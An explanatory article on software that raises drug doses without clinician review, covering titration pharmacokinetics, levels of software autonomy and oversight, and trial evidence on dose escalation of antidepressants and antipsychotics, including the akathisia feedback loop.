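# Automated increases in medication dose without clinician review: risks, past cautions and oversight

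## How drug doses are raised and what software may now decide

In autonomous dosing, software changes a patient's drug dose, and the change takes effect before any clinician has reviewed it. Insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery already do this in routine care. For most other drugs, software at most recommends a change and a doctor, nurse or pharmacist makes it, but companies, hospitals and governments are now testing how much more software can do. Dose increases need separate attention because too much of a drug can injure a patient whom the earlier dose was not harming, and with a slow-acting drug the injury may appear weeks after the increase.

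### The titration loop

Prescribers rarely know in advance how much of a drug a patient needs, because people absorb and break down the same tablet at different rates. So they titrate, which means changing the dose in steps according to how the patient responds. They give a dose, wait, measure a response such as blood pressure or a symptom score, compare it with a target, change the dose, and repeat. An increase, or a series of them, is called a dose escalation, and prescribers usually escalate because the response so far looked too small.

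Whether a higher dose will help depends on the drug's dose-response curve, which plots effect against dose. Benefit often rises with dose and then levels off, while harm may keep rising. The therapeutic range covers doses or blood levels that are high enough to help but too low to cause harm.

Cariprazine, an antipsychotic sold as Vraylar, is an example of a drug whose side effects become more common at higher doses. Its US label is *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices. In six-week trials in adults with schizophrenia, akathisia, a distressing inner restlessness, affected 4% of patients on placebo, 9% of those on 1.5 to 3 mg a day, 13% on 4.5 to 6 mg and 14% on 9 to 12 mg. About 8% of patients taking up to 6 mg gained at least 7% of their body weight, compared with 17% of those on 9 to 12 mg. These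 comparisons are rough because patients were grouped by the dose they took most often. The FDA sets the maximum at 6 mg a day because higher doses did not add enough benefit to outweigh the side effects.

### Steady state, and what happens when the dose goes up too soon

The "wait" step is the easiest to get wrong. When a patient takes a drug repeatedly, the amount in the blood builds up until the body removes each day as much as comes in. This balance is the steady state. The average level there follows from an equation for maintenance doses in StatPearls (2024), an online clinical reference, turned round to solve for the level:

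$$C_{ss,avg} = \frac{F \times D}{CL \times \tau}$$

Here $F$ is bioavailability (the fraction of the dose that reaches the bloodstream), $D$ is the dose, $CL$ is clearance (the volume of plasma that the body clears of the drug per hour) and $\tau$ is the time between doses. If a patient takes a 100 mg tablet every 24 hours, half of the drug reaches the bloodstream and clearance is 5 liters per hour, the average level is 50 mg divided by 120 liters, or about 0.42 mg per liter. Doubling the dose doubles this level, and so does halving the clearance, which can happen when the kidneys are failing even if the prescription stays the same.

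The formula gives the final level but not how long the drug takes to reach it. That depends on the half-life, the time the level takes to fall by half after the patient stops the drug. At a constant dose, the gap between the current level and steady state also halves with each half-life, so about 97% of the original gap has closed after five. Half-life is inversely proportional to clearance, so a patient whose clearance drops by half ends up with twice the level but takes twice as long to reach it, which makes the problem slower to appear. For a few drugs, including the epilepsy drug phenytoin, the level is not proportional to the dose. The body's capacity to remove these drugs saturates, so a small increase in dose can produce a large increase in level.

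Suppose a hypothetical drug has a half-life of 7 days and its dose is raised every week, from 20 mg a day to 40, 60 and then 80. The drug's level can be expressed in dose equivalents, so that a level of 10 is what 10 mg a day would sustain indefinitely. Each week the level moves halfway from its previous value to the current dose.

| Week | Daily dose (mg) | Level at end of week | Final level if the dose stays there |
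|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 42.5 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 61.25 | 80 |

After the fourth week the level will still climb by about 31% with no further increase.

Suppose that this drug starts to work at a level of 35 and starts to do harm at 55, so 40 mg a day is enough. Suppose also that a rule based only on current symptoms adds 20 mg whenever the patient is no better at the weekly check. The patient is no better after weeks one and two, so the dose goes to 40 and then 60 mg. After week three the level is 42.5, the patient has improved, and the increases stop. But the level keeps rising and passes 55 near the end of week five, almost three weeks after the last increase. If symptoms trail the blood level by a week, the rule adds another 20 mg before the improvement shows, and the level settles at 80, more than double the 35 needed.

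Waiting longer between dose increases also has a drawback. A rule that holds every dose for five half-lives would correctly stop at 40 mg, but the patient would improve in the eighth week instead of the third, which is a long wait for someone in acute psychosis.

Cariprazine resembles this made-up drug. The level of cariprazine and its active breakdown products falls by half in about a week, and the FDA warns that a dose change takes several weeks to show fully in the blood and that side effects may first appear several weeks into treatment. When doctors add the drug to an antidepressant, the label allows the step from 1.5 to 3 mg only on day 15; in trials, patients whose dose went up at intervals shorter than 14 days had more adverse reactions. But for adults with schizophrenia, the same label allows 3 mg on day 2, presumably because the illness is more urgent. Even one drug can therefore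 need different waiting times, and software that titrates it would have to account for the condition being treated.

### How a loop can escalate a dose harmfully

Delay is one of seven faults that can raise a dose when it should stay the same or fall. Most of these faults also affect human prescribers.

The measure may be wrong or noisy. If a bad weekly reading triggers an increase and a good one triggers nothing, a patient who is already on the right dose and whose reading is falsely bad one time in ten will get about five needless increases in a year. These accumulate because the loop has no rule for lowering the dose. It also cannot respond when a patient comes to need less of a drug, which happens for many reasons. The review *Pharmacokinetics in children with chronic kidney disease* explains that when kidney disease slows clearance, doctors must cut the dose, lengthen the interval or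 do both. Other drugs can reduce the required dose even more. Under the label, someone stable on 6 mg of cariprazine who starts a strong inhibitor of CYP3A4, a liver enzyme that breaks the drug down, should drop to 0.75 mg, an eighth of the earlier dose.

Some side effects look like the illness being treated. Akathisia, for example, makes people pace. SMI Adviser, an advice service for clinicians who treat serious mental illness, warns that staff can mistake the pacing for psychotic agitation, and that a higher antipsychotic dose would then worsen both the akathisia and the distress. The increased pacing could then prompt another dose increase. Side effects can also mask the benefit of a drug that is working, according to *Second to none*, a 2023 review of clozapine, the antipsychotic that doctors use when others have failed.

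When a patient misses doses, the drug can appear not to work. McCutcheon, Beck and colleagues (2017), in *Antipsychotic plasma levels in the assessment of poor treatment response in schizophrenia*, examined blood levels in 99 patients in south London whose clinicians thought them resistant to treatment. In 35 of them the level was below the minimum for a likely response, and in 12 of those the laboratory could not detect the drug at all. Only two of the 99 had had a level measured in the year before. The study could not distinguish patients who skipped their tablets from patients who clear the drug fast because of their genes, smoking or another medicine. Fast clearance may justify a higher dose. If a patient is skipping tablets, a higher prescription has no effect until they start taking it as written, perhaps on a hospital ward, and they then receive several increases at once. Asking the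 patient is not a reliable way to tell, because patients' reports, clinicians' judgments, pharmacy records and blood levels agree very little with one another.

An input or unit error can produce a large overdose in a single step. A 2011 paper, *Computational Opioid Prescribing*, calculates morphine doses from a therapeutic range of 10 to 80 micrograms per liter, with a target average of 33.7, and estimates clearance from body weight. The average American man in its example weighs 86.6 kg, or 190.9 pounds. If someone typed 190.9 into a field meant for kilograms, the estimated clearance and the dose would both be 2.2 times the correct values. Even though every step of the calculation would be correct, the average level would be about 74, and the peak after each injection would exceed the therapeutic range.

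The last fault is an objective that leaves out later harm. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Large volumes of intravenous fluid may improve the heart's output for a while but raise the risk of kidney failure later. The effect on blood pressure can be immediate, while the effect on the kidneys can take hours or days and the patient's final outcome may be weeks away. The software's developers have to choose which of these counts as success. If they choose blood pressure in the next hour, more fluid will often score well, and the score will not change if the kidneys later fail.

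### How much the software decides

At its least autonomous, software is a passive reference, in principle the same as a printed dosing table. It may also recommend a dose for a particular patient, or draft the order and hold it in a queue until a licensed clinician approves it (sign-off). With more autonomy, the software changes the dose and a clinician checks it afterwards (retrospective review), or nobody checks it.

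Several groups have published scales of software autonomy, but their labels do not correspond. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, end their scale for language models at drafted orders. Festor and colleagues also include software with no human backup, which in 2021 they thought unrealistic for drug dosing and perhaps never desirable. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, distinguish "human-in-the-loop", where a person reviews the output before any action, from "human-on-the-loop", where a person reviews the action afterwards. The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies software for billing. In its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, even a recommendation that a doctor must accept or reject can count as "autonomous", at Level I.

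A more useful question than the label is what happens to the dose if the clinician does nothing.

| What the software does | If the clinician does nothing | Nearest published label |
|---|---|---|
| Gives general information | Dose stays the same | L0 in Ye and colleagues |
| Recommends a dose for this patient | Dose stays the same | Level 1 in Festor and colleagues; Level I in AMA |
| Drafts an order for sign-off | Dose stays the same | L3 in Ye and colleagues |
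| Gives notice of a change, then makes it | Dose changes | Level II in AMA |
| Changes the dose; a clinician reviews later | Dose has already changed | Level III in AMA; human-on-the-loop in Poursoltan and colleagues |
| Changes the dose; nobody reviews | Dose has already changed | Level 4 in Festor and colleagues |

The third and fourth rows differ in what happens when a clinician does not respond. A busy clinician who ignores a queue of drafts leaves patients on their old doses, whereas ignoring a queue of notices in effect approves every increase.

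The value of a later review depends on how quickly the drug acts. Poursoltan and colleagues ask whether reviewers detect errors while correction is still possible. A week after a mistaken increase in cariprazine, the drug level has completed about half its rise, so there is still time to reverse the increase. With a drug that lowers blood pressure within minutes, a review the next morning can only establish what went wrong. Before adopting any of these arrangements, a hospital can run the software in shadow mode, recording its recommendations for real patients without acting on them. This tests whether the recommendations look right for local patients, but not whether patients do better once staff or machines act on them.

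In practice, most clinical AI still falls in the upper half of the table. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (June 2026) describes current agent systems as largely under human supervision, and faults existing governance frameworks for leaving unclear how oversight should grow with autonomy. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) suggests setting the threshold task by task, so that an agent might watch laboratory values on its own but need confirmation for riskier steps. The law is also unsettled. A bill introduced in the US House in January 2025 proposed letting AI qualify as a prescriber where a state authorizes it and the FDA approves it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). Utah is piloting software that renews prescriptions for 192 common drugs, but the program is limited to renewals, which leave the dose unchanged,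 according to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*.

### Four kinds of dosing software

The same degree of automation can rest on very different machinery, and the faults above do not threaten each kind equally.

Fixed rules are instructions that people write in advance, such as to raise the dose by a set amount when a reading is above a threshold, but never beyond a maximum. The cariprazine label is nearly such a rule, and the morphine calculation is a more mathematical version. Anyone can read a fixed rule and notice when a step for lowering the dose is missing. However, the rule can fail for patients its writers did not foresee.

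Feedback controllers measure something continuously and adjust the drug to hold it at a target, much as a thermostat does with heat. Festor and colleagues describe prototypes for the operating room that control sedation from brain-wave recordings, or blood pressure during surgery. A clinician chooses the target, and an anesthesiologist standing by can take over at any moment. The signal is frequent, the drug acts quickly, and a human has specified exactly what the machine should achieve. These favorable conditions are absent when software adjusts doses from a symptom score taken once a month.

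Policies learned from data go further, because no person specifies the dose for each situation. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the sequence of decisions that earns the highest total reward, such as survival. Unlike ordinary prediction software, which learns to reproduce a correct answer, a learned policy is meant to improve on the doctors whose decisions it was trained on. That makes it hard to check, because a disease like sepsis has no agreed best treatment to compare it with. Developers also cannot let the program learn by trial and error on patients, so they have to work from old records, which capture only part of each patient's condition. A badly chosen reward is a particular danger because it affects every dose.

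Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read free-form notes that the other kinds of software cannot use, and can draft orders when connected to a hospital's record system. A 2025 research survey by Ye and colleagues found that changes in the wording or format of a question could shift a model's medical recommendations, and that its stated reasons could sound plausible without reflecting how it had reached the answer. Agents working in electronic records also sent invalid commands, so an action could fail even when the plan was sound, which adds a new source of input errors in dosing. An August 2026 editorial, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, accepts that the evidence may support supervised use of medical agents in selected settings, but rejects autonomous prescribing on the same evidence.

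### Doses left too low

The case for automating titration is that patients can stay too long on doses that are too low. Titration takes repeated contact with the patient, and clinics can't provide enough of it. A patient who starts cariprazine alongside an antidepressant could move to the higher dose on day 15, but if the next appointment is three months away, they may spend eleven extra weeks on an inadequate dose. For a drug that needs three increases, quarterly appointments stretch the process to nine months. Software that checks in every week could shorten this considerably and, with a proper rule for lowering doses, could also catch an excessive dose before the next appointment.

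Poursoltan and colleagues also start from the premise that demand for clinical work exceeds the capacity to do it, but this doesn't show how many patients are on too little medicine. The London study gives more direct evidence, though from a small and unusual group. Patients with too little antipsychotic in their blood had been prescribed lower doses, with a median equivalent to 400 mg a day of chlorpromazine (an older drug used to compare doses), against 600 mg for the others. McCutcheon and colleagues set a deliberately low threshold and thought that several patients above it were probably undertreated too. During follow-up, 31% of the patients with low levels were admitted to hospital, compared with 11% of the rest.

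Those admissions show that leaving a dose unchanged is also a decision with risks, but they do not prove that higher doses would have kept anyone out of hospital, because many of the patients had probably stopped taking their tablets. Some needed a higher dose and others needed help taking the dose they had been prescribed, and weekly symptom scores would have looked much the same in both groups.

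## Psychiatric drugs: raising the dose when a patient does not improve

A rule to raise the dose when a patient does not improve is easy to program, and many psychiatrists already follow it. *Dose Increase Versus Unchanged Continuation of Antidepressants After Initial Antidepressant Treatment Failure* (Rink, Braun and colleagues, 2018) cites surveys in which between 11% and 45% of clinicians preferred a higher dose of the same drug when a first antidepressant had failed. Official advice conflicts. The American Psychiatric Association has recommended raising antidepressant doses as far as side effects permit, while British guidance finds no established link between dose and benefit for the most common type of antidepressant. *Zweitschrittverfahren in der antidepressiven Pharmakotherapie* (Krabs, Bschor and colleagues, 2024), a review of second steps in treating depression, reports that a German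 national guideline advises against increases unless a blood test shows too little of the drug. Developers could therefore cite national guidelines both for and against automated increases.

### Antidepressants after a standard dose has failed

The most common antidepressants are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as fluoxetine (Prozac) and sertraline (Zoloft). They block the transporter that clears serotonin, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between nerve cells.

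Rink and colleagues pooled nine double-blind trials that randomly assigned 1,273 patients to a higher dose or the same one. The patients were still unwell after at least three weeks on a standard dose, usually of an SSRI. The difference in outcomes between the groups was 0.05 standard deviations in favor of the higher dose, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.14 to 0.25. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, that is a gain of 0.4 points, with an interval from about 1 point worse to 2 points better.

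A small benefit is therefore still possible. However, the estimate from the three trials with the lowest risk of bias slightly favoured not raising the dose, at -0.15 (-0.37 to 0.07). In one of them, 195 patients who had not responded to sertraline either stayed on 100 mg or went up to 200 mg, and those who went up did worse. The patients had spent only two weeks on 100 mg beforehand, so some may have been about to improve without an increase. In the adult trials, the first phase lasted three to six weeks, so they do not show whether an increase helps people who have waited longer.

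Any evaluation of the rule has to account for late improvement. Krabs and colleagues report that among patients who had not responded to an antidepressant by week four, 22% responded between weeks five and eight with continued treatment, and a further 10% by week twelve. If software raised every non-responder's dose at week four, about a fifth of them would respond by week eight even if the increases did nothing.

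*In search of a dose-response relationship in SSRIs* (Braun, Adams and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that a first dose had failed, so it could include 33 trials comparing different doses. The largest difference between dose groups was 0.15 in favor of medium over low doses, which was too small to matter clinically and disappeared in a sensitivity analysis. Fluoxetine worked less well at 60 mg a day than at 20 mg. More patients dropped out at higher doses, mainly because of side effects.

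Furukawa, Cipriani and colleagues (2019) give the most detailed picture of this trade-off in *Optimal dose of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, venlafaxine, and mirtazapine*. They pooled 77 fixed-dose trials (19,364 participants), converted every SSRI dose into the equivalent dose of fluoxetine, and fitted a dose-response curve. The table gives their estimates relative to placebo. A responder is anyone whose depression score fell by at least half.

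| Daily dose (fluoxetine equivalent) | Extra responders per 100 patients | Extra dropouts from side effects per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 8 | 2 |
| 30 mg | 10 | 3 |
| 40 mg | 9 | 4 |
| 60 mg | 6 | 7 |
| 80 mg | 2 | 10 |

Few trials tested doses above 50 mg, so the fall in benefit at the bottom of the table is uncertain, much more so than the rise in dropouts. At 80 mg, the interval for benefit runs from 4 fewer responders to 9 more.

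The way SSRIs work may explain this. Brain imaging suggests that 10 mg of citalopram, another SSRI, already blocks about 76% of serotonin transporters, according to Krabs and colleagues. This rises to about 80% at 20 mg, 85% at 40 mg and 88% at 60 mg, so a sixfold increase in dose adds about 12 percentage points.

Higher doses of other antidepressants may have different effects. In the analysis by Furukawa and colleagues, the benefit of venlafaxine kept rising modestly above 150 mg, while the benefit of mirtazapine peaked at about 30 mg and then fell. Krabs and colleagues cite evidence that 300 mg of the older drugs imipramine and desipramine works better than 150 mg. Software would therefore need a separate dose-response curve for each drug, because a rule that is wrong for sertraline could be right for imipramine.

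An automated dosing program would also need options other than changing the dose. *The DEPRE’5 study* (Pérez, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) compared five next steps for 257 patients in Spain whose SSRI had not worked well enough. One group had their SSRI dose raised, from an average of 33 to 55 mg in fluoxetine equivalents. The other four groups each received a different treatment: adding lithium, adding the antidepressant nortriptyline, switching to venlafaxine, or adding a short course of problem-solving therapy. After six weeks, 14% of the dose-increase group had responded, compared with 28% of the other four groups combined. The evidence is fairly weak because the trial recruited only about half the patients it had planned for, the patients knew which treatment they were getting, and no group stayed on an unchanged dose for comparison.

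### How one analysis found a dose effect

Hieronymus, Nilsson and Eriksson (2016), in *A mega-analysis of fixed-dose trials reveals dose-dependency and a rapid onset*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. A mega-analysis pools the records of individual patients instead of the average results of trials. Theirs covered 2,859 patients in 11 company-sponsored trials of citalopram, paroxetine and sertraline. The lowest doses worked better than placebo but less well than higher doses, by a standardized difference of 0.21.

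Part of the disagreement is about how to measure improvement. Most trials add up 17 items on the Hamilton scale, a questionnaire that a clinician fills in. Hieronymus and colleagues argue that many patients never have some of the symptoms it lists and that others are common side effects of SSRIs, so the total can hide a real improvement. They relied mainly on one item, depressed mood. Software that uses the total score could also miss an improvement, since a drug's side effects can keep the score high while the patient's mood gets better.

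The two results mostly agree once the doses are converted to one scale. Hieronymus and colleagues found that 10 to 20 mg of citalopram, 10 mg of paroxetine and 50 mg of sertraline were too weak, and they found no effect of dose above those levels. By Furukawa and colleagues' conversions, these weak doses are all equivalent to about 20 mg of fluoxetine or less, where their curve is still rising. Both analyses therefore describe a curve that rises at first and flattens somewhere between the equivalent of 20 and 40 mg of fluoxetine.

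Two sertraline trials in the review by Rink and colleagues show the same pattern. Raising the dose from 50 to 150 mg had an estimated benefit of 0.28, though the interval included zero, while raising it from 100 to 200 mg was harmful. However, a trial of only 50 patients found a sizable gain from raising escitalopram from 20 to 30 mg, where the dose-response curve should already be flat. In a much larger Japanese trial, *Optimising first- and second-line treatment strategies for untreated major depressive disorder*, clinics treated 2,011 patients with sertraline, up to a maximum of either 50 or 100 mg. After nine weeks, the groups differed by about a quarter of a point on a 27-point questionnaire, which was not statistically significant.

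For SSRIs, the evidence justifies at most one dose increase, in patients who started at the bottom of the range and have taken the first dose long enough for it to work, followed by a different treatment if the increase fails. These trials do not support an automated system that keeps raising the dose until the symptom score falls.

### Very high doses of antipsychotics

Psychiatrists took the same rule much further with antipsychotics. In the 1970s some practiced "rapid neuroleptization", giving agitated patients injections of haloperidol and quickly building up the dose ("neuroleptic" is an older word for an antipsychotic). The method appealed partly by analogy with digitalis, a heart drug that doctors could start with a large loading dose. *Overview*, a 1979 literature review, covered studies of about 650 patients, most with schizophrenia or mania. First doses ranged from 1 to 30 mg, and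 daily totals reached 100 mg. Most patients calmed down quickly. The reviewers found no reports of major complications and saw merit in the method for agitated and belligerent patients.

However, a drug may calm a patient without treating the psychosis, so that the patient stops shouting but still hears voices. Trials from this period found no significant advantage in very large antipsychotic doses over standard ones. The very large doses were equivalent to more than 2,000 mg of chlorpromazine a day, over three times the typical prescription in the London study of blood levels. High doses of strong antipsychotics nevertheless became more common through the late 1970s and 1980s.

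Later trials of haloperidol were better controlled. Rifkin, Doddi and colleagues (1991) randomly assigned 87 newly admitted patients with schizophrenia to 10, 30 or 80 mg a day for up to six weeks and found no difference in improvement or side effects. *Further evidence of a dose-response threshold for haloperidol in psychosis* reported a two-week trial with 24 patients that found no clinically relevant advantage of 10 or 40 mg over 4 mg.

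McEvoy, Hogarty and Steingard (1991), in *Optimal dose of neuroleptic in acute schizophrenia*, first found each patient's neuroleptic threshold, the dose at which slight movement side effects such as stiffness begin to appear. They gave 106 patients this dose, which averaged 3.7 mg a day, for two weeks. They then randomly assigned 95 of them, double-blind, either to stay near that dose (average 3.4 mg) or to take two to ten times as much (average 11.6 mg) for another two weeks.

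The higher doses did not reduce psychosis further, but they regularly caused significant increases in distressing movement side effects. Of the 58 patients who took only threshold doses, 72% recovered during the trial. That figure is not directly comparable with results for the high-dose group, because it seems to include ten patients who responded and left before random assignment.

McEvoy and colleagues did find one benefit from the higher doses, a slightly larger drop in hostility. This may help explain why the practice lasted, since ward staff notice hostility before they notice a change in a patient's delusions. If software relies on a symptom score that includes hostility, it can also count a dose increase as a success even when the psychosis has not changed.

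This trial included patients who had improved on the threshold dose as well as those who had not. Coryell and colleagues (1998), in *Haloperidol Plasma Levels and Dose Optimization*, looked at poor responders. They gave 66 patients doses meant to produce either low or high blood levels, and after three weeks they reassigned some of those who had not improved by at least 30%. Eleven patients had their dose lowered, five had it raised and 20 stayed the same. Over the next two weeks, the patients on lowered doses improved significantly more than those on raised doses, but the difference was no longer significant by the end of the sixth week.

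The comparison is tiny, and the groups differed from the outset because the patients whose doses fell had started on high levels and those whose doses rose had started on low ones. The study does show that a lower dose can be a reasonable response to a lack of improvement, an option the simple rule does not allow. Scans again suggest why higher doses add so little. Haloperidol's occupancy of dopamine receptors, its main target, levels off at about 80% when blood levels are between 4 and 10 nanograms per milliliter. Coryell and colleagues aimed for 8 to 18 in the low group and 25 to 35 in the high one.

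Practice took much longer to change. The Royal College of Psychiatrists published a consensus statement on high-dose antipsychotics in 1993. Yet *Reducing the use of high dose antipsychotic medication* (Pantall, Warwicker and Brownell, 2021) found that 56% of the male inpatients whose records were checked at a hospital in Birmingham, England, were on high-dose treatment in 2015, and 16% in 2018. The paper notes that high doses increase the risk of dangerous heart rhythms and sudden death. Guidelines now keep them as a last resort, according to *Prevalence and predictors of high-dose antipsychotic therapy among adult psychiatric inpatients*, a 2026 study from Baghdad. Software trained to imitate the prescribing in the 2015 Birmingham records would have learned to give high doses to more than half of similar patients.

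### The akathisia loop

The rule of raising the dose when a patient does not improve is dangerous as well as ineffective, because antipsychotics can cause akathisia, an inner restlessness. Akathisia affects between 14% and 35% of patients on antipsychotics and increases their risk of suicide and of abandoning treatment (Gerolymos, Barazer and colleagues, 2024, *Drug Efficacy in the Treatment of Antipsychotic-Induced Akathisia*).

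Kandra (2025), in *Aripiprazole- and Lurasidone-Induced Akathisia*, describes a 46-year-old man whose depression had persisted despite many drugs. His doctors added 20 mg a day of lurasidone, an antipsychotic that can strengthen the effect of an antidepressant. About two weeks later he had "inner jitters" and could not keep his legs still. The doctors stopped the lurasidone, and the restlessness disappeared within days. Later they tried 2 mg of aripiprazole, another antipsychotic. Within about a week the restlessness returned, more severe and this time with anxiety and low mood. It disappeared again when they stopped the aripiprazole.

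His doctors recognized what was happening because they examined him and knew the dates. Suppose instead that software had only a weekly symptom score.

1. The patient starts the drug and, days or weeks later, develops akathisia.
2. He reports that he is anxious, sleeps badly and cannot sit still, and his score rises.
3. The software treats the higher score as a worsening of the illness and raises the dose.
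4. The higher dose makes the restlessness worse, so the next score is higher still.
5. The software raises the dose again, and continues until it reaches a maximum, the patient stops taking the tablets or somebody intervenes.

Kandra warns that human prescribers can make the same error. The usual first steps against akathisia include lowering the dose or changing the drug, so the rule is wrong to raise the dose.

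A simple equation shows why the loop does not correct itself. Let the score at dose $D$ be

$$S(D) = S_0 - B(D) + A(D)$$

where $S_0$ is the score without treatment, $B(D)$ is the relief that the drug brings and $A(D)$ is what akathisia adds. Once $B$ has flattened, any further increase can only push the score up. In the made-up example below, the untreated score is 20, the target is anything under 10, and the software begins at 10 mg.

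| Daily dose | Relief | Added by akathisia | Score | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 11 | 0 | 9 | Never tries this dose |
| 10 mg | 12 | 3 | 11 | Raises the dose |
| 20 mg | 13 | 6 | 13 | Raises the dose |
| 30 mg | 13 | 9 | 16 | Raises the dose |

The patient could have reached the target on 5 mg. After two increases he is on 30 mg and has lost most of the benefit. The rule fails because the score, though an accurate sum of his symptoms, does not separate those caused by the drug from the rest.

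### Other reasons for a bad score

The Japanese sertraline trial measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. Three of the items cover sleep, concentration, and being unusually slow or fidgety. Akathisia can raise the scores on all three while the patient's mood stays the same.

Mania can also mislead software that adjusts doses using symptom scores. It is a state of abnormally high energy, little sleep and poor judgment that antidepressants can trigger, especially in people with bipolar disorder. A patient who is becoming manic may score worse on sleep, concentration and restlessness, which would lead the software to increase the antidepressant that triggered the mania. Another may feel wonderful and score better, so the software would record an improvement and leave the dose unchanged while the mania develops. In either case the patient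 needs urgent review and usually has to stop the antidepressant. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire has no item for elevated mood, so even a close reading of the answers might not reveal the problem.

Missed doses create another loop. Doctors may often overlook them, as the low blood levels in London showed, and stopping an antidepressant can itself cause symptoms such as dizziness, poor sleep and unstable mood. Krabs and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which about 31% of patients who stopped an antidepressant had such symptoms, compared with 17% of those who stopped a placebo. Someone who keeps forgetting tablets may therefore report bad sleep and low mood, get a higher dose, and have a bigger drop in drug level the next time they forget. Rink and colleagues note that high SSRI doses may increase the risk of withdrawal symptoms.

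A total score cannot separate these cases, because quite different patients can have the same total and need opposite treatment.

| What is happening | What the patient may need | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is too low | A higher dose | A low blood level although the patient takes every tablet |
| The drug has not had time to work | More time | The date of the last dose change |
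| Akathisia | A lower dose or another drug | Direct questions about an urge to move, and watching the patient |
| Mania | Urgent review, usually stopping the antidepressant | Questions about energy and need for sleep, and what relatives have noticed |
| Missed doses | Help with taking the tablets | Pill counts and blood levels |

Some of this information is easy to collect. Software could, for example, block a dose increase if the score had worsened within a few weeks of the previous one, and prompt a clinician to check for akathisia. This check would still depend on honest and observant patients. People with akathisia often struggle to describe it, as Kandra points out, so clinicians need to ask about it and look for signs of it.

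### What software would learn from the records

Software trained on the records of thousands of treated patients, instead of programmed with hand-written rules, is prone to an error called confounding by indication. Doctors give more treatment to patients who are doing badly, so the treatment can appear to cause the bad result.

GENDEP, a trial in nine European psychiatric centers, shows how strong the effect can be. It randomly assigned patients with depression to escitalopram or nortriptyline for 12 weeks, and doctors could raise the dose of either drug if the patient needed more. Hellier, Emsley and Pickles (2020), in *Estimating dose-response for time to remission with instrumental variable adjustment*, analyzed the 380 patients with dose records. They expressed each dose as a fraction of the recommended maximum and averaged it over the trial.

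Patients on higher doses took longer to recover. The correlation between average dose and time to remission was 0.27, and when Hellier and colleagues split the patients into two groups by dose, the average time was 7.8 weeks in the lower group and 9.4 weeks in the higher one. This is probably because doctors kept raising the dose for patients who remained ill, while those who recovered early never needed an increase, rather than because more antidepressant delays recovery.

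Hellier and colleagues tried to remove this bias with an instrumental variable, something that changes the dose but has no other connection to recovery. They used the random assignment of drugs, since the average relative dose was 13 percentage points lower with nortriptyline. They predicted each patient's dose from the assigned drug and facts recorded before treatment. The difference between the actual and predicted doses largely reflected how badly the patient was doing, so they included it as a separate term in their model of recovery. The estimated effect of dose on the speed of recovery went from slightly negative (-0.03) to clearly positive (0.88, with an interval from 0.15 to 1.60).

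The reversal shows that the raw correlation is a poor guide to the effect of dose, but it is weak evidence that higher doses work. The method assumes that the choice between two different drugs affects recovery only through the relative dose. If escitalopram is the better drug for these patients, the calculation wrongly attributes its advantage to dose. Hellier and colleagues tested this assumption and found no sign of a separate drug effect, but their estimate had a very wide margin of error. A second version of their model implied that going from no drug to the full recommended dose makes remission more than 20 times as likely at any given moment, which is hard to believe when randomized comparisons of SSRI doses find almost no difference.

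Software trained on records like these can make opposite errors, depending on how the developer uses the records. Suppose 100 patients start on a standard dose, and a higher dose has no added effect. By week four, 60 have responded and stay on the standard dose. Doctors raise the dose for the other 40, and about nine of them (22%) respond by week eight, as they would have done anyway. If the software compares the two groups, the response rate is 100% on the standard dose and only 22% on the higher dose, so increases appear harmful. The software might then withhold an increase from someone whose dose really is too low. If it uses only the outcomes after each increase, it will attribute the nine responses to the higher dose, and increases will appear to work. If it is trained to imitate doctors, it will raise the dose whenever a patient has not improved, whether or not that helps.

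More records of the same kind would make these wrong answers more precise without correcting them. Records would be more useful if they included why the doctor changed the dose, the drug's level in the blood and whether the patient was restless. Randomized comparisons of dose are better still, so this section gives more weight to the trials of SSRIs and haloperidol than to much larger collections of routine data.

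### Ceilings for particular drugs

A maximum dose limits how far any of these loops can raise the dose, but it has to suit the drug. Citalopram's dose is limited because high doses may lengthen the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Patients usually cannot feel this change, and depression scores do not measure it. The FDA's limit is 40 mg a day. In the Spanish trial, which ran from 2008 to 2012, doctors could prescribe up to 60 mg, then the European maximum. Software that still used that older limit would allow 50% more than the FDA does.

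The limit also leaves little room to raise the dose. In the mega-analysis by Hieronymus and colleagues, 20 mg of citalopram seemed less effective than 40 mg, and they too cautioned against exceeding 40 mg. If they are right, 40 mg is both the lowest fully effective dose and the highest safe dose.

A new dose limit causes a different problem for patients who are already above it. The US limit led doctors to cut doses on which some people had been stable, and some of those patients may have done worse. The imaging results suggest that most should lose little benefit, since going from 60 to 40 mg reduces transporter blockade only from about 88% to 85%. But the average is a poor guide for a patient who clears the drug quickly and needed 60 mg to reach an ordinary blood level, and a sudden cut can cause withdrawal symptoms. Software that enforced the new limit overnight for every patient would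 make all of these cuts at once. A safer design would immediately block new increases above the limit and refer patients already above it to a clinician, who could check the heart with an electrocardiogram and plan a gradual reduction.

A limit in milligrams is not enough for lithium, because its safe range is defined by blood level. Pérez and colleagues aimed for 0.5 to 0.8 millimoles per liter, and their patients averaged 0.54 on about 494 mg a day. Doubling that dose, or halving the rate at which the body clears lithium, would raise the average patient's level to about 1.08, well above the target range.

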